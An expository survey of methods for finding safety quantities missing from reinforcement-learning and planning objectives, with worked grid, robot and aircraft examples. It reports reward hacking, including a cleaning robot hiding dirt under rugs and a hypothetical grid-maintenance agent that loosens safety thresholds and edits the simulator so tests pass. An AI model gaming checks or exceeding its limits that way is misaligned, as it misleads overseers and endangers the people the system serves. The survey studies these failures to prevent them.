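# Finding safety quantities missing from an objective before release

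## What it means for an objective to leave out a safety quantity

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The rule that turns behaviour into reward may be a formula written by an engineer, code written by a language model, or a neural network that learns to predict what people would approve of. Planning software for robots and power grids works similarly, but usually searches for the lowest cost instead of the highest reward. In all these cases, the search responds only to what the rule measures. If a nursing robot earns reward for scratching a patient's arm and loses none for pressing too hard, nothing in its training favours a light touch.

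*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods in which language models write and revise reward code, describes a simulated robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch. The robot earned at least 75% of the reference reward, the scoring rule that ships with the simulator. At one point it also pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward may have no term for excessive force, or it may have one that is too weak to matter, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. The two faults need different repairs and different ways of catching them beforehand.

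### Objective, policy, trajectory, return

The objective is the rule that scores a system's behaviour and that training or planning maximises. In reinforcement learning it takes the form of a reward function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, lay out the other terms with self-driving cars in mind. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses actions: for each state of the world, it gives a probability to each available action. Start a policy from some initial state, say a car parked at the kerb, and it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that makes up one run. The reward function R gives a number to every step, and the return of the trajectory is the sum of those numbers:

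G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here s is a state, a is an action and τ is the whole trajectory. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over starting states and chance events. Engineers who work with costs flip the sign, so a cost of $2,000 is a return of −2,000.

An omitted safety quantity is a measurable feature of the world that matters for safety but has no term in the objective. Requiring it to be measurable excludes vague concerns about a system. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) shows how to turn a broad aim into something a computer can score. For example, "drive safely" becomes "minimise collisions", which becomes peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). In an example of omission from Knox and colleagues, a driving reward that counts progress towards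 the destination but ignores the passengers may well produce a car that accelerates and brakes violently.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and much-cited statement of the problem, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. They write that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest, and the robot may do serious damage for even a tiny gain on its task. They expect such side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of a room or a city tends to reflect what people want, and a disturbance moves it away from that.

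An objective that leaves out a safety quantity doesn't penalise a system for making that quantity worse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Law Informs Code* (2022), says that a system that optimises some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The likely reason is that variables compete for resources such as speed, money and capacity, so the system can improve what the objective measures by taking resources from what it ignores. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a version of this. Under its assumptions about shared limits and diminishing returns, continued optimisation of an incomplete set of attributes can drive true utility arbitrarily low.

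Amodei and colleagues also point out that a designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that needs the same protection. They discuss a general penalty on changing the environment, which wouldn't require such a list. The crudest version grows with the distance between the present state and the starting state, and it would make an agent resist changes that other people make or that would have happened anyway. Without a good general penalty, somebody has to find the missing terms one at a time.

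### An invented example: two lines and a cheap plant

The numbers in this example are made up. A grid operator must serve 100 MW of demand at the lowest cost. A remote plant sells power at $20 per megawatt-hour and sends it over two parallel lines, each rated at 80 MW. A local plant, which doesn't need those lines, sells power at $60 per megawatt-hour.

Plan A takes all 100 MW from the remote plant and costs $2,000 an hour. Plan B takes 80 MW from the remote plant and 20 MW from the local one, and costs $1,600 + $1,200 = $2,800 an hour. If the objective includes only cost, Plan A is better because it is $800 an hour cheaper.

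Suppose one line trips and the local plant cannot raise its output before the surviving line overheats. Under Plan A, the surviving line must carry 100 MW, or 125% of its 80 MW rating. Under Plan B, it carries 80 MW, which is exactly its rating. The objective omits the overload that would follow a trip, which is 20 MW under Plan A and zero under Plan B. To reverse the ranking, a penalty on that overload must exceed the $800 difference between the plans, so it must be more than $800 ÷ 20 = $40 per MW.

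As long as no line trips, both plans meet demand without setting off an alarm, with each line carrying 50 MW under Plan A and 40 MW under Plan B. A month of trial operation without faults would show the operator only that Plan A is cheaper. Similarly, in an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), testing a robot on tracks without lava cannot show that its reward ignores lava.

Real grid operators have a rule for this. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines the "(N-1) criterion", which requires that after the loss of an element such as a line, the remaining elements can cope with the new situation without breaking security limits. Under Plan A, the grid is in what the regulation calls an "alert state", meaning that everything is within limits now, but a listed failure would push the grid outside them and the available remedies would not be enough.

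Research on learning systems for grids started without the N-1 rule. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of entries to the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions and related work, notes that the basic rules of the test environment anticipate no outages, whereas real operators generally keep to N-1. The reward functions it collects depend only on the current state of the grid. One common choice rewards unused capacity on each line. Applied to the invented grid, its formula gives 1.22 for Plan A and 1.50 for Plan B, so it favours the safe plan even though it has no term for trips. An omission need not do harm if another term moves with the missing quantity. This result is partly luck, however, because a line with plenty of room now may have to carry everything later.

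Such a gap can be closed by changing either the environment or the objective. From 2020, the competition's organisers included an adversary that attacks lines in one track's environment, so that a plan with no reserve could lose the game. Others changed the objective. The reward in *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) has a base part for the intact grid and a second part that cuts lines one by one and adds up the overload on those that remain. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) likewise removes one line at a time to assess thermal security.

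### Three faults that resemble an omission

An observer who sees only that the operator runs Plan A cannot tell why. Four different faults would produce the same choice:

| Fault | How the objective treats overload after a trip | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted quantity | No term | $2,000 | $2,800 |
| Weight too small | $10 per MW | $2,200 | $2,800 |
| Loophole | $50 per MW, using a table of line ratings that the planner can edit | $2,000, once the planner enters a rating of 100 MW | $2,800 |
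| Policy failure | $50 per MW | $3,000 | $2,800 |

An objective can include a quantity but give it too little weight. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed objectives in four simulators and trained systems of different sizes on them. In one traffic simulation, the objective penalized lane changes too lightly, and performance on the true objective fell. Penalizing acceleration too lightly did not cause such a drop. Their simulated epidemic is a case of actual omission, because the objective counted infections and the severity of restrictions but had no term for political cost. Pan and colleagues instead class it as an "ontological" error, their term for an objective that expresses a concept through the wrong measures. Larger models imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection, which kept hospital use low but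 would probably have been unpopular.

Tuning can correct a badly weighted term but cannot add a missing one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that automatic revision has this limit in practice. Most of the paper's reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly adjusted the coefficients.

In a **loophole**, the objective includes a term for the safety quantity, but the system satisfies it in a way nobody wanted. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a five-by-five room with four patches of dirt and a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty. A robot can carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it. Over 20 room layouts, a hand-coded policy that hid the dirt had an average sensor score of 24.0 and put no patches in the bin, while one that carried dirt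 to the bin scored 23.9 and put in an average of 3.6 patches. A network trained on the sensor's score alone also learned to hide dirt and put none in the bin.

A term that measures something badly can be hard to distinguish from an omission, since one could call "dirt under rugs" a measurable quantity with no term. The difference is whether the designer included a term meant to represent the thing at stake. Osei's objective has a term for cleanliness that measures it badly, while the cost objective in the grid example has no term meant to represent reserve capacity.

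A policy can fail even when its objective is sound. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The objective was correct in both cases, and adding a term to it would have fixed neither problem.

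### The attribution test

Comparing the returns of a harmful run and a safe run shows whether the objective or the policy is at fault. Both runs start from the same initial state, and their returns are computed under the objective as written. The objective is at fault if the harmful run's return is at least as high as the safe run's; otherwise, the policy is at fault. Knox and colleagues recommend a careful form of this comparison, in which the safe run is the harmful run with the smallest change that removes the bad behaviour.

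In the table, when the overload term is missing, Plan A scores −2,000 and the alternative scores −2,800, so the objective is at fault if the policy chooses Plan A. With a working $50 overload penalty, Plan A scores −3,000, which is worse than the alternative, so a policy that still chooses it has failed. The test cannot distinguish a missing term from a small weight or a loophole, because Plan A scores higher than the alternative in all three cases. Someone has to read the objective to find out which it is.

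The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines an objective as misspecified when it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. Scoring a harmful run above a safe one reverses that order. A tie also counts against the objective, because nothing in it then steers the system away from the harm. By contrast, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes low reward in the new environment in its definition of a policy that pursues the wrong goal.

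*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool, shows that an agent's behaviour alone can mislead people about whether its reward is at fault. An agent in a small grid earns 10 for reaching a goal, and the user can edit the reward for falling into a pit. The agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs with the pit at +5, and in all ten with it at +20. At +5, the best policy goes to the goal, for a return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit (later rewards count for less), but the agent had found the nearby pit and stopped looking. The pit becomes the best destination when its reward is above 7.774, so at +20 the agent was doing what its objective rewards most. Jueng reports first misreading the +5 case as a fault in the reward.

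A fair comparison sets the pit run against a safe run that also does the task well. In the same grid, an agent that wanders forever, losing 0.1 per step, has a return of −2, while the pit run has a return of +5. This gap doesn't show a fault in the objective, because the wandering agent has failed to learn the task.

Many published results do not include enough information to apply the test. Knox and colleagues examined eight driving papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive, and only three reported return. For the other five, a reader cannot easily tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor learning. Behaviour that looks safe can also be misleading. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier language models scored well on the visible reward in several small text-based worlds but badly on a hidden safety score. In one world they looked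 safe, but they had misunderstood the environment.

### Four techniques, and what counts as a find

Adversarial search looks for environments or initial states that make the system fail, using a definition of failure written by the evaluator. Inspecting the highest-reward behaviour means checking whether anyone would want the runs that the objective scores best. In auditing and interpretation, people examine the objective itself, either by reading a hand-written reward term by term or by probing a learned reward model to see what it responds to. In hazard analysis, domain experts start from the losses they want to prevent and work back to the actions that could cause them, often using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The results can then be compared with the objective.

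Each of these methods can produce a long list of worries, so a finding counts as a real omission only if the quantity was absent from the objective, the method pointed to it before release, and someone traced the fault to the objective rather than the policy. The last condition excludes much of what adversarial search turns up, because a car that crashes under a heavy crash penalty has a policy problem. A flaw that researchers plant on purpose, like Osei's rugs, does not count as a discovery either, but planted flaws let researchers measure a method's detection rate, the share of omissions known to be present that it finds.

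The scratching robot nearly meets the standard. Its excessive force was discovered in simulation, before any patient was involved, in a run that scored well on the reference reward and poorly on a separate reward for human preferences. Watching the run might not have been enough, since *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists contact force among the quantities that are hard to see on video. To fully meet the standard, the example would also need evidence that the reference reward has no penalty for excessive force and that a gentle scratch from the same starting position earns no more reward than the forceful one.

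## What tests and inspection can reveal in principle

Some omissions are beyond the reach of any test, and a little algebra shows which. Suppose that the objective people actually want, R\*, is a weighted sum of features of the world, and that the designer wrote down every feature except one:

R\* = w·φ + v·ψ

R = w·φ

Here φ is the list of features in the written objective, w is the list of their weights, and w·φ is the sum of each feature times its weight. The omitted quantity is ψ, and v is the weight it should have had, which is negative if ψ does harm. For the scratching robot, φ might include strokes on the itchy spot, and ψ would be the force on the patient's arm. Capital letters denote totals over a whole trajectory τ, so the two returns are G\*(τ) = w·Φ(τ) + v·Ψ(τ) and G(τ) = w·Φ(τ).

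### Omissions that leave behaviour unchanged

Suppose Ψ has the same value, c, on every trajectory available from a given start. Then G\* = G + vc on each. Adding the same number to every return cannot change which return is highest, so a system that maximises R and one that maximises R\* choose the same behaviour. No behavioural test in that environment can reveal that R omits Ψ, however long it runs. For example, in a grid where no line trips, the actual overload is zero under every plan.

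If ψ does vary, a test exposes the omission only when the variation is large enough to change the choice. R and R\* rank two runs differently only if the gap in v·Ψ outweighs an opposite gap in w·Φ. For example, a robot that happens to scratch best with a light touch will behave well under either objective. Santos-Grueiro (2026) makes the general point in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that finite behavioural tests cannot separate hypotheses that produce the same behaviour under test and different behaviour elsewhere.

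Inferring the reward from the behaviour of human experts, which reflects R\*, may not solve this problem. Experts' behaviour reveals nothing about situations they never meet, and even complete knowledge of an expert's policy does not fully determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that, in a known environment, behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", a family of state-based adjustments that leave the best policy unchanged. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with a harder case, in which the features are also unknown. Many rewards then fit any expert policy, so the method needs extra assumptions, for instance that the reward changes as seldom as possible over time. Such an assumption selects a simple explanation, which may not be the one containing the missing safety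 term.

### The lava example

*Inverse Reward Design* gives the standard illustration. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on her training map, which is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot is later deployed on a map that is 5% lava. Alice never thought about lava, so a robot that optimizes her reward as written may drive straight through it.

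The paper's proposal is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she tends to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour, by her own true standards, on the map she had in mind. If w̃ stands for the weights she wrote and w\* for the true ones, the model is

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average total of each feature when the robot follows w̃ on the training map, and β says how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate w\*.

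Suppose the robot reaches the target once and crosses two cells of grass and no lava, so that φ̃ = (1, 2, 0). If the true weights are (10, −1, 0), then w\*·φ̃ = 8. If they are (10, −1, −100), the result is still 8, because the −100 is multiplied by zero. Both sets of weights explain Alice's choice equally well, so her reward carries no information about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about the lava weight as it was at the start.

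In the experiments, the robot drew a sample of possible weights from this distribution and planned for the worst of them. It avoided the lava, but it would also avoid a giant pot of gold, since gold would be just as unfamiliar. According to the paper, the uncertainty will probably be better used to ask the designer follow-up questions, which is also more relevant to finding omissions before release. The designer can use a very uncertain weight to identify which feature to check, but someone must first produce a map with lava on it.

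In the simplest experiments the robot had a ready-made lava detector, which is unrealistic for a hazard nobody foresaw. A harder version gave it only 50 raw numbers for each cell. The robot still avoided lava when the reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell, including lava, into dirt, grass or target. The method also needs a space of possible rewards that contains something close to the true one. According to the paper, if the robot recorded terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no reward in that space would represent the true one well. So the inference can flag a quantity that nobody named, but only if the data contain some trace of it.

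### What reading the objective can show

Reading R avoids the problem of unchanging behaviour, because the reader doesn't have to wait for lava to appear. But if φ stays fixed and ψ changes, R stays the same, just as it does when the colour of the walls, the day of the week or anything else the designer left out changes. Nothing in the formula shows that ψ is missing, so the reader can find the gap only by checking the formula against a list that already includes ψ. Probing a learned reward model presents the same difficulty, because the prober has to decide which inputs to vary.

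In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) propose a way to score objectives before release. They model a system that divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. They prove that the system puts no more effort into the uncovered dimensions than the designer would want, and generally less. Their "distortion index" for a dimension is the weight that effectively drives the system's behaviour divided by the weight the designer would give it. For an uncovered dimension the index is 1 − λ, where λ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives behaviour. With λ = 0.8, a correctly weighted dimension scores 1 and every uncovered one scores 0.2.

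To compute the index, someone must estimate how much the designer cares about each dimension by asking experts or users, so the dimensions must already be named. All omitted dimensions get the same score, so the index does not show which of them matters most. It is useful for finding wrong weights, but it can find omissions only among dimensions that someone else has listed.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the checklist could never be complete for a very capable system. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This second step is a loophole in the sense used above,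 because the tests were meant to measure risk. They write that a designer can patch any one such failure after identifying it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

They support this with a lower bound on how much information a safe reward must contain. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a single safe outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If p is one in a million, the first factor is multiplied by a million, because the designer has to provide for all the cases in which a given safe outcome is unavailable.

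The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, and it rules out what makes checklists useful, which is that a single entry such as "force on people" covers an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and his co-authors extend the result to clusters of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the second factor may stay just as large, but this needs a further assumption about which outcomes are attainable. The argument makes it doubtful that anyone could finish a list for a superintelligent system, but it has much less bearing on a robot arm with a narrow job.

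### When an omission is harmless

In the power-grid example, a reward for unused line capacity partly stood in for the missing overload term. A simple calculation shows how far such a link can help. Suppose a robot's objective subtracts 1 point per joule of motor energy but omits force, which should carry a penalty of 3 points per unit. If every joule produces 2 units of force, the correct penalty is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 points per joule, so the omission has the same effect as setting the energy weight too low. If energy is the only term in the objective, both penalties rank all runs identically. If there are other terms, the robot may still use too much energy, but the energy penalty discourages force to some extent.

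Suppose the robot discovers it can lean its weight on the patient, which produces a lot of force for almost no energy. Energy use then no longer tracks force, so the objective no longer limits force at all. A designer who had checked ordinary runs would have found that energy use did track force.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. Training moves the system away from the base policy, sometimes abruptly in more capable agents, and the correlation may not hold elsewhere. This can happen even if the system does not understand the proxy's flaw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that keeping only the highest-scoring outputs can make errors common that were rare in the original model.

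In the content-recommendation example from *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, raising the objective can lower true utility because the quantities the platform cares about compete for resources. These are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the objective contains only the first two. The squares of the four quantities can sum to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. Putting all resources into the two scored quantities gives about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility at first rose with the objective, then levelled off and fell below its starting point. A test that stopped early would have shown both improving.

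An omission is safe under any amount of optimisation if raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces a reversal. If it also leaves out the bedroom, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. Roughly, omissions are safe when the omitted items together matter no more than any single included item.

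Even the safe case fails if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy that omits the kitchen scores them 0.6 and 0.5, but the owner's true reward scores them 0.6 and 1.5, so the ranking is reversed. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help. However, a useful unhackable proxy does exist for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do.

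This is a demanding standard, and according to the paper, "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Some reversals involve behaviour that would hardly ever arise in training, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. A reversal also doesn't show that anyone is worse off than before, since a robot that cleans only the attic still leaves the house cleaner than no robot would. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore measures harm against a "baseline value", which is what people would get if nobody deployed the system.

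*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes a similar comparison. It counts a proxy as hackable only if the proxy's best policy earns less true reward than a chosen reference policy, and it proves that its repaired proxies avoid this. This guarantee is weaker than unhackability, but a designer can hope to achieve it. It prevents the policy from doing worse than the reference policy overall, but harm that the reference policy already does can remain.

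### How many clean runs are enough

Where an omission does change behaviour, the harm may still be rare. If a system fails with probability at least ε on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failure in N runs is at most

(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN)

and setting e^(−εN) = 0.05 gives N = ln 20 / ε ≈ 3/ε.

For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε, a tester needs about 3/ε runs without a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car maker for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95% confident that the accident rate is below one per 100 million miles, the maker needs about 300 million miles without an accident. A car with exactly that accident rate would have a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without an accident. Simulation is cheaper but can still require many runs. One of their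 simulated humanoids fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so the same confidence would have taken about 330,000 episodes, more than the humanoid's entire training.

The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble those after release and that the tester recognises a failure on seeing one. The second assumption is harder to meet when a quantity is missing from the objective. If the missing quantity is violent braking and the tester counts only collisions as failures, all 300 million miles may contain the harm and still count as clean, so more runs will not help. If the scratching robot presses too hard every time, a single run contains the evidence, unlike with the rare crash, but someone has to measure force to find it.

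### Certifying an objective with a few questions

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) shows that a short exam can replace lengthy random testing if the robot acts optimally for some reward and that reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot shares with the human tester.

Take any state, an action a that is optimal under the human's reward, and an action b that is not. Let Φₐ and Φ_b be the expected feature totals after each action if the robot then follows the human's optimal policy. The human's reward weights w satisfy w·(Φₐ − Φ_b) > 0. If the robot's weights w′ satisfy the same inequality for every such state and pair of actions, then anything optimal under w′ is also optimal under w. Most of these inequalities are redundant. A standard calculation removes the redundant ones, and the tester then needs only enough questions to check the rest.

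In a small island world with a reward of 50 for a green goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for blue water, two questions are enough to test a robot's preferences. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more white cells, and the other checks that it prefers white cells to water. In a driving simulator, where the test had to be approximate, one six-question exam classified rewards with 100% accuracy against a simulated human. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy. But these tests only work if the robot can answer questions about its rewards or preferences. Brown and colleagues prove that observing a finite number of actions can never give an exact certificate without further assumptions, because a robot that acts at random may choose correctly every time by luck.

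Suppose some of the white cells also contain birds' nests, which the human cares about. The test covers only green, white and blue, so a robot with weights of 50, −1 and −50 passes and still walks over a nest whenever that saves a step. The certificate is correct for R but does not cover R\*. Brown and colleagues call shared features their "biggest assumption". They answer that the features can be arbitrarily complex, even learned by a neural network, and that an imperfect set may still give a useful approximate test. A second theorem needs no list of features and uses two test environments to certify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments. But the tester must already know the true reward for every state, and must be able to build arbitrary environments and read the robot's whole policy in each.

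The same algebra suggests a way to detect the missing nests. A tester can show a person two routes that cross the same number of cells of each colour, where only one passes over a nest. The difference in Φ is zero, so no choice of w can produce a preference. If the person firmly prefers one route, something is missing from φ. Brown and colleagues cite work on robots that detect when their features cannot explain a person's input and ask for more. Nobody needs to have listed nests beforehand, but someone has to show that pair of routes and the person has to see the nest.

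### Named and unnamed quantities

Methods for finding omissions therefore differ in whether someone must name the missing quantity beforehand. Someone must do so to write an exam of the kind just described, or to make a list for checking a formula. The same is usually true of adversarial search, where the quantity has to be part of the failure condition. A search whose failure condition measures contact force can find the initial states where force is worst, but one that measures only whether the itch was scratched will miss the injury.

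A person who judges whole runs, and not only by the terms in the objective, can notice a quantity that the objective leaves out. They may object to the highest-reward behaviour before they can say what is wrong with it. The quantity must be visible in the runs they watch, and it must either vary between those runs or be bad enough in all of them to attract attention. The uncertainty in *Inverse Reward Design* partly automates this by flagging unfamiliar terrain, but the designer still has to say what is there.

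Hazard analysis falls between the two. The experts must name a loss, such as injury to the patient, but they need not know at the start that contact force is the quantity to measure. They can work back from the injury to contact force if they know the task well enough.

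## Simulation experiments that search for failures

Random testing needs an impractical number of clean runs to rule out a rare failure. Adversarial search needs far fewer because a program tries to make the system meet the evaluator's failure condition, such as "the car hits a wall". The program picks the starting conditions or controls what the environment does during a run.

### Predicting which starts will fail

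Uesato and colleagues built their search for two simulated systems: a racing car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a humanoid, which fails if it falls over. The car's initial state is the shape of the track, and the humanoid's is its starting pose. The search relies on a predictor f(x), a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from initial state x. With a perfect predictor, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent again and again from the single worst start. Because the real predictor makes mistakes, the search tries a variety of bad starts instead:

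1. Draw many initial states at random (1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses).
2. Compute f for each of them, which costs almost nothing compared with a run.
3. Run the agent from the state with the highest f.
4. If the agent does not fail, return to step 1.

The predictor is hard to train because it needs examples of failure, and a finished agent rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained it on starts and outcomes recorded during the agent's own training, when the agent failed more often, and included the stage of training as an extra input. For example, an early humanoid might fall in 10% of runs that start crouching and 1% of runs that start upright, while the finished one falls in 0.01% and 0.001%. A predictor that had learned the early rates would overestimate the finished agent's rates by a factor of 1,000. It would still rank crouching starts as riskier than upright ones, and the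 search uses only the ranking.

Across five agents of each kind, random testing needed a median of 1,000 episodes to make the car crash, while the search needed 5. For the humanoid, the medians were 110,000 and 33. The median speed-up, calculated per agent, was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. In the median case, the expected time to find a humanoid's fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which reran the starts that had caused failures in training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes on the humanoid. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all of those starts.

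A tester cannot read the failure rate off these runs, since they all come from unusually bad starts. Uesato and colleagues use a separate procedure for that. It draws starts at random, keeps each one with a probability that rises with f, and corrects for this bias by giving each outcome the weight

W = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is how often the start occurs in the environment and q(x) is how often the procedure picks it. Suppose hairpins make up 1% of tracks, but the procedure picks them for half of its runs. Each hairpin run then counts as 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 of a run. If the car crashes in 5% of all runs, always on hairpins, the estimated failure rate is 5% × 0.02 = 0.1%.

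A poor predictor makes this estimate noisier, but the estimate is still right on average as long as the procedure never excludes a start that can lead to failure. To come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the procedure needed 750 runs for the car, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

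The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the failures of the finished agent. That is reasonable for crashes and falls, which become rarer with practice, but failures caused by a quantity missing from the objective may become more common as the agent improves. Early in training, a scratching robot may hardly ever reach the patient's arm, and only a competent one can discover that leaning on the arm is a good way to keep contact. In the epidemic simulation of Pan and colleagues, too, the larger models produced the unwanted behaviour. A predictor trained on the early robot would have few hard presses to learn from, and none if nobody had recorded force during training.

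### Searching for the most likely path to failure

Some failures depend less on the start than on what happens afterwards. Adaptive stress testing fixes the initial state and searches over disturbances, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of other people. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that a search can make almost any system fail if it may choose these freely. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely path to a failure, and train the search with a reward of its own:

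- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −d, if the run ends without one, where d says how narrowly the system escaped
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the third part gives likelier paths a higher score. Suppose one path to a collision needs three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1. Its overall probability is 0.001, and its logarithms sum to −6.9. Another path needs one disturbance with a probability of 0.01 and two with a probability of 0.5. Its overall probability is 0.0025 and its logarithms sum to −6.0, so it scores higher. All failures receive the same bonus, so the scoring does not favour severe failures over marginal ones.

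The search method is Monte Carlo tree search. It cannot see inside the simulator and controls only the seeds of the random number generator. Each seed fixes what happens by chance in one time step, so a list of seeds fixes a whole run. The search builds a tree of these lists by repeating the same steps between one and three thousand times in the main experiments. Each time, it starts at the root and follows seeds that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new branch and completes the run with random seeds. It then uses the run's total reward to update its reward estimate for every seed along the path. The best run is easy to reproduce because the same seeds always give the same run.

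### What the search found in an aircraft system

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers write a cost function for the system, and a computer works out in advance which instruction has the lowest expected cost in each situation. In their review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe a large cost for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction.

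The failure condition was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none. Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the search then steered the pilots, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

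In several two-aircraft cases, the planes crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to respond. A plane told to climb while it was above the other was below it by the time the pilot obeyed, and so climbed towards the other plane. In other cases, a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction, or two planes were flying level at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. Lee and colleagues considered most such behaviour very rare in real flying.

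The most useful discovery was a failure involving three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates which aircraft climb and which descend by sending messages between pairs of aircraft, and in this case all three received conflicting messages. They ended up with the same climb rate, so no vertical gap opened between them. The development team already knew about this fault and was working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X side by side with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace, and looked for paths on which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. The 28 paths came from 10 starting positions, and the 39 came from 22. Some of the 28 reflect a deliberate choice to have ACAS X wait longer before alerting, which avoids unnecessary alerts.

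### What changed the cost function

Lee and colleagues gave their results to the development team "to inform development and assess risk". Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues had also written in the original 2015 paper on the method, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, that the insights would inform later design decisions. But the 2018 discussion of the individual findings does not connect any of them to a change in the cost function. The closest remark concerns sudden manoeuvres, for which a designer could tune ACAS X to intervene earlier but would get more alerts. That would change the balance between two terms already in the cost function.

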